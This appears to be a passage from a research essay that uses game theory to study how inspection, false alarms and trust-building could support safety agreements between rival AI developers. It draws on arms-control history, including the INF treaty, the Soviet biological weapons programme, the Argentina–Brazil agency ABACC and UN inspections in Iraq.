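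Game theorists call this an inspection game. Gan cites 1996 work by Avenhaus and Canty on the timeliness of inspection and on deterrence in such games. In the running Prisoner's Dilemma variant, suppose that each inspection lowers A's payoff by 0.3 and always reveals skimping in time. B is then indifferent between investing and skimping when A inspects 25 per cent of the time, the same threshold as before. Revealing skimping raises A's payoff from 0 to 3, so A is indifferent about inspecting when B skimps 10 per cent of the time. When each side decides for itself, these two rates are the equilibrium.

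If A could commit to inspecting slightly more than a quarter of the time, B would never cheat. This is a reason to write the frequency of inspections into the agreement and set the money aside in advance, instead of letting each developer inspect when it feels suspicious. The countries in Gan's model commit in this way, paying for monitoring before either decides whether to cheat.

### False alarms

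Fudenberg and Koh assume that news is always true, and Gan assumes the same of monitors' findings. Real inspectors would sometimes report a breach by a developer that had kept its word. A log might be missing, or a large computing job for customers might look like a training run.

Suppose each quarterly check of an honest developer has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, independently of the other checks. Over three years, or 12 checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^12, or 46 per cent. With two honest developers there are 24 checks, and the chance rises to 71 per cent. If each developer automatically abandons the agreement after any alarm, it will probably collapse within three years even though nobody has cheated.

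Developers that foresee this have less reason to begin. Let *f* be the chance that a false alarm breaks up cooperation during the year, and suppose that each developer then gets 3, as it does when it reverts to skimping after a real discovery. Mutual investing is now worth 10 − 7*f*, and required trust in the assurance game becomes

*p*\* = (4 − 3*d*)/(7(1 − *f*)).

With two developers and a 5 per cent error rate each quarter, *f* is 34 per cent. If the checks catch half of all real breaches in time, required trust is 54 per cent, compared with 36 per cent if there were no false alarms and 57 per cent if there were no checks. Automatic retaliation therefore cancels nearly all the benefit of the checks. In the Prisoner's Dilemma variant, it raises the lowest detection probability that sustains cooperation from 25 per cent to 54 per cent, so catching half of all breaches is no longer enough.

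Developers can reduce the harm from false alarms by investigating before they retaliate. Suppose each alarm leads to a second, more thorough inspection that confirms 90 per cent of real breaches and mistakenly confirms 5 per cent of false alarms. The developers then act on 45 per cent of real breaches, and the chance that they wrongly end the agreement in a given year falls to about 2 per cent. Required trust drops to 39 per cent. A milder response, such as suspending cooperation for one quarter instead of permanently, would also help, but it would reduce the penalty for cheating.

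Investigating takes time. In Gan's example, support ends at month 14.8 instead of month 18.9 if there is a one-month delay between a finding and the restart of development, and at month 10.9 if the delay is two months. Towards the end of a long pause, the countries might have to choose between acting on a doubtful alarm and acting too late.

### Is imperfect verification good enough?

Katzke and Futerman claim that verification "could be far from perfect and still enable cooperation", and Gan's game gives this some support. The temptation to cheat is stronger in that game than Katzke and Futerman assume, yet a 32 per cent chance of detection is enough to deter cheating.

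But a check that deters a calculating rival gives poor protection against one that cheats anyway because it misjudges its chances or cares only about winning. At Gan's threshold, a secret advance still succeeds 68 per cent of the time. Reducing this to 10 per cent at the start of his pause would lower each country's payoff by about 5.2, more than three times what it gains from cooperating. A country that could not survive one successful breach would get little reassurance from knowing that cheating leaves a rival worse off on average.

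How a country should react to an alarm depends on how confident it must be that its rival is complying in order to keep cooperating. Suppose it is 95 per cent confident, and then receives an alarm from checks that catch half of all breaches and wrongly accuse an honest rival 5 per cent of the time. Its confidence should fall to 66 per cent. A country that requires only 11 per cent, as in Katzke and Futerman's corrected payoff table, would keep cooperating, but one that requires more than 90 per cent, as in their example of the United States, would start racing.

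They also suggest that verification may mainly serve to create some initial trust, which would then grow as states saw the treaty being kept. The same checks give this some support. If the rival either always complies or always cheats, each clean report multiplies the odds that it is complying by 1.9. A country that starts out 50 per cent confident of its rival's compliance is 93 per cent confident after four clean reports. An alarm divides the odds by 10, and it takes nearly four more clean reports to restore them. So imperfect checks can build trust, provided that the parties don't abandon the agreement over an occasional alarm.

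### What else the inspectors see

More thorough checks would reduce both kinds of error, but rivals often refuse them. In 2020, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman asked why arms control agreements are so rare when arms races are so expensive. Their answer, as Katzke and Futerman report it, is that monitoring thorough enough to show that a state is complying may also reveal enough to threaten its security. Inspectors who come to confirm that an army lacks one kind of weapon may learn which kinds it has. If no level of access is both informative enough and safe enough, the states may prefer the arms race even if both would honour a treaty.

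To include this danger in the running example, suppose that accepting inspection lowers a developer's payoff by *k*, whatever its rival does, because the rival learns something useful. If the developer refuses to sign, both go on skimping and it gets 4. Signing and investing is then worthwhile when *p* is at least (4 + *k* − 3*d*)/(10 − 3*d*). A light inspection that catches half of breaches and lowers the payoff by 1 requires 41 per cent trust. An intrusive one that catches 90 per cent and lowers the payoff by 3, as much as the lead is worth, requires 59 per cent, so it is harder to agree to even though it would work better once in place.

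How severe the conflict is depends on the technology. Katzke and Futerman describe work by Vaynman and Volpe, who consider how easily an inspector can tell a technology's civilian uses from its military ones, and how deeply the technology is embedded in the economy and the armed forces. Arms control is easiest when the uses look different and the technology is not widely embedded. Inspectors need to see more when the uses look alike, and more of what they see is sensitive if the technology is widely embedded.

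On this basis, Katzke and Futerman expect arms control to fail for AI in general but think it is promising for superintelligence. A project to build superintelligence would need huge data centres unlike those for ordinary uses, and no economy would depend on it yet. States could also keep its training computers away from those that run military systems. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that the argument would weaken if developers learned to spread training across many sites or needed much less computing power. The argument also concerns an agreement not to build something. Two companies that want to check each other's safety work face a harder problem, because that work involves the models and methods they compete on.

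### Conduct and capability

Secrets aside, learning how advanced a rival is can make a race safer or more dangerous. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states racing to build a dangerous technology. Each state has some research capability and chooses a level of safety, and each unit of safety reduces its performance in the race by one unit. The winner deploys the technology, and the lower its level of safety, the more likely a disaster that harms both states.

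If the states learn that they are far apart in capability, they compete less and the leader can be careful, but if they learn that they are close, both cut safety to win. Which effect is larger depends on decisiveness, Emery-Xu and colleagues' term for how much a small lead in performance improves a state's chance of winning. They find that the race is safer when capabilities are public than when each state knows only its own, unless decisiveness is high.

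The risks below come from solving the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues for a case in which the better performer always wins, as Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman assumed in their 2016 model of an AI race. The case also assumes that each state's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, that 1 unit of safety is enough to prevent disaster, and that each state thinks losing is as bad as a disaster.

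| What the states know | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Neither state's capability | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 33% |
| Both capabilities | 42% |

For states that know neither side's capability, cutting safety improves the odds of winning too little to be worth it. States that know both capabilities choose their level of safety based on the gap. A leader that is ahead by 0.3 can maintain 0.3 units of safety and still be sure of winning, so the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. If the two are level, neither can maintain any safety without risking defeat, so disaster is certain.

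When luck matters more, the results are less extreme. At a decisiveness of 4, two equal states each choose half a unit of safety, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. If one is ahead by 1 unit, it chooses full safety and the chance falls to about 15 per cent. Ignorance is also dangerous, because a state may race against a rival that is far from succeeding. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of the Manhattan Project, which the United States pursued without knowing how far Germany had got. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail.

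The effect of openness may also change as a race goes on. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) expects reliable monitoring to reduce the pressure to rush in the early stages, because a leader that can see its rival is years away can wait until its system is safe enough to be worth deploying. But if monitoring later shows a lagging developer that its rival is about to finish, the laggard may deploy an unsafe system at once to avoid losing everything. Tan argues for this pattern in words and does not derive it from his equations.

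The sprint depends on two assumptions. The first is that the winner takes nearly everything. Tan suggests removing this pressure by guaranteeing the loser a share of the prize. The second is that a developer that holds back only lets its rival go first, so it faces the same risk of catastrophe either way. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, a firm that stops can cause its rival to stop, which removes the risk. A laggard that saw its rival about to finish would have less reason to panic if it could also see that the rival had stopped and had not resumed.

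Developers might therefore do best to have inspectors report on conduct but not on capability. An inspector could tell A whether B had done the safety work it promised without describing B's models or saying how close B was to its next breakthrough. This would protect B's secrets and avoid revealing to two rivals that their capabilities are close. But if the inspector reports that B has not done the work, A has to decide whether to retaliate, and it can hardly judge whether the report is a false alarm without seeing some of the inspector's evidence.

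## How much trust must exist before verification can work?

Learning that one firm has stopped racing doesn't help if its rival would keep racing anyway. Fudenberg and Koh also model this possibility. Each firm is either "rational", and stops once its rival has stopped, or "crazy", and never stops whatever it learns. Neither firm knows its rival's type. They find that if trust is too low, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even if both firms have good intentions.

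### Stopping together and stopping first

In the same example as before, each firm gets 10 if both stop now and 1.18 if both race until disaster. A firm that stops while its rival never does gets 0.74. Suppose that proof of a stop takes two years on average to reach the rival (ω = 0.5), and that each firm assigns probability *p* to its rival being rational. Odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), are easier to work with than probabilities; a probability of 20 per cent equals odds of 0.25.

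Suppose the firms agree to stop on 1 January. On that day, a firm can stop as agreed or continue until it has proof that its rival has stopped.

| This firm's plan | Rational rival | Rival that never stops |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the agreed date | 10 | 0.74 |
| Carry on until proof arrives | 5.45 | 1.18 |

The 5.45 comes from the formula (*r* + ω)/(*r*(ω + *r* + λ − α)). It is well below 10 because a disaster may happen while the firm waits for proof. Waiting therefore leaves the firm 4.545 worse off if the rival is rational and 0.436 better off if it isn't. Stopping on the date is worthwhile if the odds that the rival is rational are at least 0.436/4.545, or about 0.096 (a probability of about 9 per cent).

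Now suppose there is no agreed date, and a rational rival will race until it hears that the firm has stopped.

| This firm's plan | Rational rival | Rival that never stops |
|---|---|---|
| Stop first | 3.24 | 0.74 |
| Race | 1.18 | 1.18 |

If the rival is rational, the firm gains 2.067 by stopping first, because the rival will also stop if it learns of this before a disaster happens. If the rival never stops, the firm again loses 0.436. Stopping first is therefore worthwhile only if the odds that the rival is rational are at least 0.436/2.067, or about 0.211, a probability of about 17 per cent.

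Fudenberg and Koh prove that these two thresholds divide trust into three zones. When trust is below 9 per cent, no rational firm ever stops. A firm that has heard nothing can't tell whether its rival will never stop, is rational but still racing, or has stopped without the news getting through. On balance, it does better to wait for proof than to stop, whatever it expects a rational rival to do. Because only a firm that has stopped can provide proof, none ever arrives.

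Between 9 and 17 per cent, rational firms could either stop at once or race until disaster, and both outcomes are equilibria. Neither firm would stop first, but each would stop on a set date if it expected the other to do the same. Two firms in this range may need little more than a conversation about the date.

Two rational firms are unlikely to race endlessly if each is more than 17 per cent confident in the other. The probability that they do is at most (0.211/odds)², where "odds" is each firm's confidence expressed as odds. This limit is 40 per cent when each firm's confidence is 25 per cent, and 4.4 per cent when it is 50 per cent.

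These figures apply only when both firms are in fact rational. A firm that never stops will eventually cause the disaster by itself. If each firm has an even chance of being that type, disaster is certain in three cases out of four, even if every rational firm stops immediately. The thresholds are low because racing is worth little in this example, so a firm risks little by trusting its rival. The thresholds measure how much trust a firm needs before it will try to end the race, and the attempt may still be likely to fail.

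### When faster news does harm

Getting news faster makes it easier for one developer to stop first but harder for developers to stop together. The table shows how much trust each option requires in the same example.

| Average delay | Stopping together | Stopping first |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 7% | 30% |
| 2 years | 9% | 17% |
| 1 year | 12% | 11% |
| 6 months | 18% | 8% |
| 1 month | 52% | 5% |

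With a one-month delay, a firm that broke its promise to stop on 1 January could expect proof by February that its rival had stopped, and would run little extra risk by waiting. Each firm is therefore tempted to wait and see what the other does. If both wait, neither stops, and neither gets the proof it is waiting for.

Suppose each firm's trust in the other is a little over 8 per cent (odds of 0.09). If news takes more than about 2.3 years to arrive, the firms can stop together. If it takes between about seven months and 2.3 years, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If it takes less than about seven months, stopping first becomes worthwhile, and endless racing is no longer an equilibrium. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore prevent an agreement that was possible with slower monitoring.

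The danger arises only in a narrow band of trust, from about 7 to 12 per cent in this example. Firms with more trust than that find it worthwhile to stop first before the loss from waiting falls far enough to make the agreed date fail. When news travels fast, the firms would do better to agree on who stops first than on a date.

The problem doesn't arise in the running example because each developer must choose before it can see anything, so better detection always lowers the trust required. But a developer that can delay its own safety work until it has inspected its rival's is in the same position as Fudenberg and Koh's firms.

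Some trust is required even when news is instant. A firm that stops first still loses 0.436 if its rival turns out to be the type that never stops. If the rival is rational, the firm gains 10 − 1.18, or about 8.82. Stopping first is therefore worthwhile only if the odds that the rival is rational are at least 0.049, a probability of about 4.7 per cent. Better monitoring can't lower this minimum, because the firm can learn what its rival will do only by stopping, and it can't start again.

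### What the thresholds depend on

The trust required depends on the rate of disaster, λ, so 5 or 10 per cent may not be enough for real developers. If λ is 0.6 instead of 1, racing is less dangerous and the firms have more to lose by stopping alone. They then need about 38 per cent trust with a two-year delay, and 13 per cent even with instant news.

The model also has only two firms. Fudenberg and Koh extend their result about perfect observation to larger groups, but not their results about trust. In a larger group, a single firm that never stops is still enough to cause the disaster. If the payoffs stayed the same, a firm with four rivals would have to think each of them about 65 per cent likely to be rational before it would stop first, compared with 17 per cent for a single rival.

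Real developers can also restart, which would reduce what they lose by stopping alone. But a rival that had stopped could restart too, so proof that it had stopped would be less reassuring. Fudenberg and Koh note that threats to resume could support an earlier stop but could also prolong a race. They have not yet worked out which effect is larger.

The never-stopping firm need not be crazy, though the assumption about types may seem the least realistic because few executives would race towards certain ruin. In this example, a firm stops after its rival only if it believes that λ is greater than 0.5. A firm that put λ at 0.4 would keep going for what it considered good reasons, and its rival could not tell it from the crazy type. Trust in this model therefore includes confidence that the rival takes the danger seriously.

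In another respect, the model assumes little about a rival. A "rational" firm only has to want to avoid disaster more than it wants the gains from racing alone. It need not be kind or honest, and it may prefer to stop second so that it can get ahead. A developer could think its competitor unscrupulous and still trust it to be rational in this sense.

### Is arms control possible only when nobody needs it?

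Critics of arms control have long argued that political relations must improve before agreements can do any good. The strategist Colin Gray argued this in *House of Cards* (1992), describing an "arms control paradox" in which states have less interest in limiting their weapons the more reason they have to fight each other. Sibylle Bauer, who thinks arms control is still useful, summarises the paradox as the claim that it is impossible when needed and unnecessary when possible.

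Dodge (2026), in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, applies the argument to a century of American policy. She argues that negotiating does not by itself improve relations, and that hostile governments use it to restrict the American weapons that worry them most. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, argues that agreement with Russia and China cannot be reached because both want to displace the United States, while the United States wants stability. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American research institute critical of arms control, published both works.

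If Trachtenberg is right about what Russia and China want, the obstacle is conflicting aims rather than distrust. Each side would understand the other correctly, and better information would only confirm the conflict. His argument applies to a Prisoner's Dilemma, and to the extreme version in which the threat of retaliation does not deter cheating. It applies less well to rivals who would both prefer to cooperate but doubt each other. Yet Trachtenberg also quotes Ronald Reagan's remark that the superpowers were armed because they mistrusted each other, not the other way round. If mistrust was the cause, inspections that reduced it should also have reduced the demand for weapons.

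In the running example, cooperation in the assurance game requires 57 per cent trust without checks and 36 per cent with checks that catch half of all breaches in time. Developers whose trust lies between those figures need an agreement and can have one. Gray's paradox would hold among such rivals only if their trust lay outside that range, since an agreement is impossible below 36 per cent and unnecessary above 57 per cent. In the Prisoner's Dilemma variant, the same checks make cooperation possible above 56 per cent trust, and they remain necessary however high trust rises, because even complete trust is not enough without them.

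The paradox is too strong as a general rule, but it could still describe most real rivalries if their trust is usually below the lower threshold. It is hard to tell from the order of events whether it does. If states sign agreements only once their trust has passed a threshold, better relations will always come before agreements, even if the agreements then improve relations a great deal further. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control and the Impact of the Russia-Ukraine War* argues that restraint and better relations reinforced each other during the Cold War.

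### A first step that only a willing rival would take

Rivals whose trust is below the threshold may be able to raise it by their own conduct. Cheap talk can't do this reliably, but costly signals, which are acts that a trustworthy player would be willing to take and an untrustworthy one would avoid, can do better. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, finds that such signals can reassure trustworthy players if those players are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

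Suppose two developers each think there is a 30 per cent chance that the other is willing (has the payoffs of the assurance game) and a 70 per cent chance that it is unwilling (has the payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma). A 30 per cent chance is well below the 57 per cent needed for a willing developer to invest, so neither would invest if there were only one round. They agree instead to hold a trial before the main round, with payoffs 80 per cent as large as the main round's. Each will see what the other did in the trial, and a willing developer will invest in the main round only if both invested in the trial. The table gives each type's expected payoff over the two rounds, assuming that willing rivals invest in the trial and unwilling ones skimp.

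| Type of developer | Invests in the trial | Skimps in the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Willing | 8.2 | 7.9 |
| Unwilling | 8.8 | 9.1 |

A willing developer that invests has a 30 per cent chance of getting 8 in the trial and 10 in the main round. Otherwise it gets nothing in the trial and 4 afterwards. This is slightly better than skimping, which would lead a willing rival to treat it as unwilling. An unwilling developer skimps in the trial, which reveals that it is unwilling. It could invest to fool its rival, then skimp in the main round and collect 12, but it would give up its best chance to exploit a willing rival in the trial, and would get nothing there if its rival was also unwilling. After the trial, two willing developers each know that the other is willing.

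The size of the trial matters. If it were half as large as the main round, an unwilling developer would get 7.9 by faking and only 7.2 by skimping straight away, so investing in the trial would prove nothing. If it were as large as the main round, a willing developer would expect 8.8 from investing and 8.9 from skimping, so nobody would invest. If *t* is the initial trust and *s* is the size of the trial relative to the main round, the types separate when

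4*t*/(2 − *t*) ≤ *s* ≤ 6*t*/(4 − 7*t*).

At 30 per cent trust, a trial works if it is between 71 and 95 per cent of the size of the main round. At 20 per cent trust, it must be between 44 and 46 per cent. Below about 18 per cent trust, no trial size works.

Kydd's own conclusion is more optimistic. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, quote his 2005 book as claiming that willing states can cooperate "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with". This is true for the payoffs they use to set out his model. A willing player gets 2 from mutual cooperation and an unwilling one gets 2 from exploiting its rival, so both gain equally from winning the rival's trust. A suitable trial then exists at any level of trust above zero, though it must be smaller when trust is lower. In the running example, however, winning the rival's trust is worth 8 to an unwilling developer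 (12 instead of 4) and only 6 to a willing one. At very low trust, the unwilling developer is therefore more eager to take the risk, and Kydd's condition fails.

Even when the types can separate, they may not, because skimping in both rounds is still an equilibrium if everyone expects everyone else to do it. Kydd sets this equilibrium aside as unrealistic, arguing that players with enough trust would not choose the worse outcome when a better one is available. That is a strong assumption about rivals who are already stuck in the worse outcome.

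### How people respond to reassurance

Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people at Purdue University in Indiana, nearly all of them undergraduates. In each game, the computer paired two players at random. Each player learned whether they were willing or unwilling, and whether the chance that the other was willing was one third, one half or two thirds. They played two rounds, with first-round stakes between 0.2 and 2 times the second-round stakes.

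The signals worked roughly as Kydd's theory implies. When the first round was worth a fifth as much as the second, willing players accounted for fewer than 60 per cent of the cooperative choices in the first round. When it was worth twice as much, they accounted for nearly 85 per cent. Players also became more confident in a partner who had cooperated at higher stakes. Pairs of willing players did best when the stakes were moderate.

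Willing pairs cooperated much less than the theory predicts. Across all levels of trust, just over 40 per cent of them cooperated in the second round at the best stakes. At the highest level of trust, the figure peaked at 54 per cent, although the theory predicts 100. At the lowest level, between 60 and 80 per cent of willing pairs failed to cooperate even at intermediate stakes. Initial distrust therefore mattered a good deal more than Kydd's conclusion suggests.

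Many willing players who defected seem to have been too pessimistic. With two-thirds trust and first-round stakes of 0.6, players earned an average of $0.91 by cooperating in the first round and $0.65 by defecting. When cooperating was the better choice, players who defected in the first round guessed their partner's type correctly 65 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for those who cooperated. The defectors also raised their trust less when their partner cooperated.

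These students, like those in the experiments on watching, had clearer information than developers would. If worst-case thinking is common even then, developers should probably plan for a reassuring step to sway their rival less than it should.

### Accepting inspection as a signal

Kydd's trial works only if each side can see what the other did in it. Otherwise, an unwilling developer could skimp on safety work in the trial, report that it had invested, and then exploit its rival in the main round. When safety work is hard to see from outside, some verification has to come before the reassurance. This weakens the claim that beliefs must improve before verification, because good conduct can't improve those beliefs until someone can check it.

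Agreeing to inspection can also be a costly signal of good intentions, because a party with something to hide has more to lose from being inspected. According to Yoder and Haynes, one way a state can show good intentions is to join institutions that constrain its behaviour.

Of the two inspection schemes described earlier, the light one catches half of breaches in time and lowers each developer's payoff by 1. The intrusive one catches 90 per cent and lowers it by 3. Suppose inspection begins only if both developers sign, and an unwilling developer means to skimp under either scheme. Against a rival that invests, it would get 12 − 8(0.5) − 1 = 7 under the light scheme, more than the 4 it gets by refusing. Under the intrusive scheme it would get 12 − 8(0.9) − 3 = 1.8, so it would refuse. A willing developer would get 7 from the intrusive scheme if its rival also invested, so it has good reason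 to sign.

The intrusive scheme therefore separates the developers before the inspectors arrive. The light scheme requires 41 per cent trust. Two developers that begin with 30 per cent would not sign it, because anyone might sign it and so a rival's willingness to do so would do little to raise trust. The intrusive scheme requires 59 per cent, but because it is harder to accept, a rival's willingness to sign it would raise trust from 30 per cent to near certainty.

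An unwilling developer could also sign the intrusive scheme and comply, which would give it 7. Its signature would then show only that it intended to comply while inspections lasted, but that is enough for the duration of the agreement.

Signing stops being a reliable signal of willingness if it gives an unwilling developer something else it wants. If the developer learns secrets worth 3 to it from its rival's inspection, its payoff from signing and skimping rises from 1.8 to 4.8, and it will sign. Keeping each developer's inspection findings from its competitors would therefore protect the signal as well as the secrets. A refusal doesn't prove bad intentions either, because a willing developer would refuse if inspection lowered its payoff by more than 6. This might happen if the inspectors had to see the methods its business depended on.

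### Starting small

Economist Joel Watson's *Starting Small and Commitment* (1999) studies partners who are unsure of each other but can choose how much to put at stake as they go along. The best arrangements generally begin with low stakes that grow over time. Trustworthy and untrustworthy partners are quickly told apart, and two trustworthy partners can cooperate however pessimistic they are at the outset.

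The running example suggests why a longer schedule helps. With a single main round, no trial can separate willing developers from unwilling ones if trust is below about 18 per cent. If the developers divide the main round into ten equal parts and stop cooperating after any breach, an unwilling developer that has fooled its rival can exploit it only once, on a tenth of the stakes. This lowers the minimum trust to about 2.5 per cent.

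Starting small also limits what a developer loses if it misjudges its rival. Suppose an unwilling rival behaves well for the first nine of ten equal instalments, then skimps on the last. The developer still gets 9 in total, more than the 4 it would have got by skimping throughout. But if the first nine instalments together carry only a tenth of the stakes, it gets 1.

Two willing developers may also be tempted to speed up the schedule and move to full cooperation after a few good months. If everyone expects this, an unwilling developer needs to behave well only for those months, so early good conduct is much weaker evidence of willingness. Watson (1999), in *Starting small and renegotiation*, examines schedules that partners would not want to rewrite later. Under these schedules, it takes longer to tell willing partners from unwilling ones. A verification agreement that set the schedule in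 advance and made it hard to change would keep early good conduct useful as evidence.

Small steps give the least protection when most of the danger lies in a single decision. A developer might comply with every inspection for years in order to be trusted at the moment when one system could give it a decisive lead. Its record would look the same as that of a developer that intended to keep the agreement, so its rivals would need to be able to detect a breach at that last step in time to respond.

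## Which came first between past rivals, trust or inspection?

The United States had long wanted to inspect Soviet military sites, but the Soviet Union refused until 1987, when it agreed under Mikhail Gorbachev, according to the encyclopedia article *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*. Inspection therefore came before much of the trust that grew between the two countries over the next few years, though it followed a change in Soviet policy. The order is just as hard to determine in other rivalries. Five cases are easier to compare if one asks the same questions about each: what the rivals believed beforehand, who checked what, what the checks found, and how beliefs and conduct changed.

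### Soviet missiles and Soviet germs

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Mikhail Gorbachev and Ronald Reagan signed on 8 December 1987, required the Soviet Union and the United States to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Each side's inspectors counted the other's missiles at the start, watched their destruction, and could visit listed sites at short notice. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation puts the limit on short-notice visits at 20 a year for three years, then 15 a year for five years and 10 a year for another five. Each country could also keep up to 30 inspectors at one of the other's factories. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, the Americans went to Votkinsk, where Soviet workers had assembled missiles of a type the treaty banned. The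 Soviet inspectors went to a former rocket motor plant at Magna, Utah.

The first inspectors arrived suspicious. FAS quotes an American at Votkinsk as saying that "everything is suspect" and that the Soviets had to prove otherwise. American teams carried out 108 inspections in the first six weeks, according to a Soviet official cited by FAS. By the time inspections ended in 2001, the Americans had carried out 851 at 133 sites, and the Soviet Union and later Russia 540 at 31 sites, according to the Acronym Institute. The Soviet side had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the American side 846.

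People who took part came to think better of each other. In The Moscow Times (2012), George Connell, a Marine colonel and one of the first American commanders at Votkinsk, remembered the Soviet rocket officers he had worked with there with "the greatest respect". Others described lasting friendships, and there were some marriages. But the memories of officers who worked together for years don't show how far their governments' beliefs changed. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the United States complained from at least 2013 that Russia was violating the INF treaty, and the United States withdrew in 2019. INF inspections had ended 12 years before 2013, so it is hard to know whether they would have prevented a breach or only revealed it sooner.

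While American inspectors were watching the factory gates at Votkinsk, the Soviet Union was running a secret biological weapons programme. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile such weapons. Britain's original proposal included on-site inspections, and the United States, which had ended its own offensive programme in 1969, supported the proposal. In 1971 the Soviet Union agreed to back a treaty, but only without the inspections, and Britain and the United States gave way to get its signature. The treaty took effect in 1975. According to the Atlantic Council, the Soviet Union had by then begun an enormous expansion of its programme, which employed around 60,000 people.

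In May 1990 the United States and Britain protested to the Soviet Union about its biological weapons programme. The Soviet reply was false. CISSM (2013), a research centre at the University of Maryland, recounts that Victor Karpov, the deputy foreign minister who was to deliver it, told the scientist who brought it to him that "none of what is written here is true". American, British and Russian experts began visiting one another's facilities under a 1992 agreement. The encyclopedia article *Biological Weapons Convention* quotes David Kelly, a British expert who took part. He thought the visits had provided evidence of Soviet violations from 1975 to 1991 but had "failed dramatically", because Russia never fully accounted for the programme.

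The visits also made later inspections harder to agree on. UnHerd (2022) reports that the United States has mostly blocked attempts to add verification to the treaty, because of commercial sensitivities that date back to those visits. This resembles the problem Coe and Vaynman identified, in which inspectors learn more than the inspected side can safely reveal.

The Soviet Union thus accepted inspection of missiles it was willing to destroy and refused inspection of weapons it went on to make. That fits reassurance theory, in which accepting a check is informative because a cheat would prefer to avoid it. But Soviet governments had refused on-site inspection for so long that their refusal in 1971 was weak evidence of an intention to cheat. Their acceptance in 1987 was informative only about missiles, because Moscow was still violating the biological weapons agreement when it let inspectors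 into Votkinsk.

The biological case supports the narrow conclusion that a state can sign a treaty it means to break if nobody will check. It doesn't show that inspection would have stopped the programme. If the United States and Britain had insisted on inspections, the Soviet Union might not have signed at all. Weapons work of this kind is also much easier to hide than a missile, since a vaccine laboratory can look very like a weapons laboratory.

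### Argentina and Brazil

In the 1970s Argentina and Brazil were competing to master nuclear technology, and each had reason to wonder whether the other would build a bomb. They had also been arguing about hydroelectric dams since 1966. Relations began to improve long before any inspections. In 1980 the two military governments signed an agreement to cooperate on nuclear energy, and their technical experts began to meet informally. Argentina returned to elected government in 1983 and Brazil to civilian rule in 1985. Physics Today's *ABACC to the future* describes a warm relationship between the new presidents, Raúl Alfonsín and José Sarney, who declared in 1985 that both programmes were exclusively peaceful.

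Argentina and Brazil then opened their most sensitive plants to each other. In 1987 Sarney visited Pilcaniyeu, where Argentina was working on uranium enrichment, a process that can produce fuel for power stations or material for bombs. Alfonsín visited Brazil's enrichment plant at Aramar in 1988. These visits verified very little, because a president on a tour can't tell whether any uranium is missing. But they let each country see how far the other's work had got, which a government with a secret bomb project would probably have wanted to hide. According to the Wilson Center, in 1988 the two countries also set up a permanent committee that met every 120 days, alternating between the countries, and arranged a joint visit to Argentina's reprocessing work at Ezeiza.

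Formal inspection between Argentina and Brazil came last, after Brazil had already changed its conduct. In September 1990 Brazil's new president, Fernando Collor, went to a military base in the Amazon and threw a spadeful of lime into what was to have been a nuclear test site. On 18 July 1991 he and Argentina's new president, Carlos Menem, agreed to create the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). NTI describes its remit as all nuclear material in all nuclear activities in both countries. Both governments supply the inspectors, who carry out missions almost every day, according to ABACC.

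*Physics Today* credits ABACC with creating the trust that the two countries needed to give up the option of nuclear weapons for good. But by its own account, they had already been building trust for eleven years when ABACC was created, and it's hard to imagine the military governments of the 1970s agreeing to daily inspections. Each form of access seems to have needed slightly more trust than the one before it, and probably produced some of the trust that the next one needed. Of the five cases, this one best supports the idea that trust and inspection can grow together, with neither clearly first.

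### Iraq, where inspection did not remove suspicion

Iraq accepted inspectors in 1991 because it had lost a war. The United Nations required it to declare and give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, and kept economic sanctions in place in the meantime. Its opponents had good reason to be suspicious. According to the Washington Institute's *Nuclear Arms Inspections in Iraq* (2002), Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran and its own citizens, and was thought to have been a year away from a workable nuclear weapon before the war.

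The UN commission UNSCOM carried out the inspections from 1991 to 1998. Its first findings deepened distrust. A former inspector, writing in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, recalled that Iraq at first declared no nuclear or biological programmes. When his colleagues tried to enter a military site, armed guards blocked them while trucks carried equipment out of the back gate, and the Iraqi side fired at inspectors who chased the trucks. In March 1992 Iraq announced that it had destroyed its remaining banned weapons, without outside witnesses or records, but UNSCOM did not believe it.

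American forces invaded Iraq in 2003 to remove the weapons and found that it no longer had them. Why Iraq had not done more to prove this is still debated. Braut-Hegghammer argues in *Cheater's Dilemma* that Iraqi leaders could not decide how much to reveal, because neither further revelations nor continued denial seemed likely to get the sanctions lifted. Another explanation is that cooperation threatened Saddam Hussein's safety, because inspectors hunting for hidden weapons in the late 1990s were investigating the security services that protected him. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, concluded that he had wanted to keep the ability to rebuild his weapons while appearing to cooperate. On that view, his opponents had judged his intentions correctly even though they were wrong to think he still had the weapons in 2003.

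If Iraqi leaders expected sanctions to continue whatever the inspectors found, they had little to gain from helping them.

A government can also remain suspicious after many clean reports if a cheat would probably have passed the same inspections. Suppose the government is 5 per cent confident that a country is complying, and uses the checks described earlier, which catch half of all breaches. Eight clean reports in a row would raise its confidence to about 90 per cent. If the country hides things so well that the checks would catch only one breach in ten, the same rise would take about 50 clean reports. Inspectors who have seen equipment leaving by the back gate may well assume that they are in the second situation.

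Iraq shows that inspectors can be present for years without creating trust. It is weaker evidence about rivals who inspect each other by agreement, because only Iraq was open to inspection and the other side could punish it.

### How American nuclear utilities check each other

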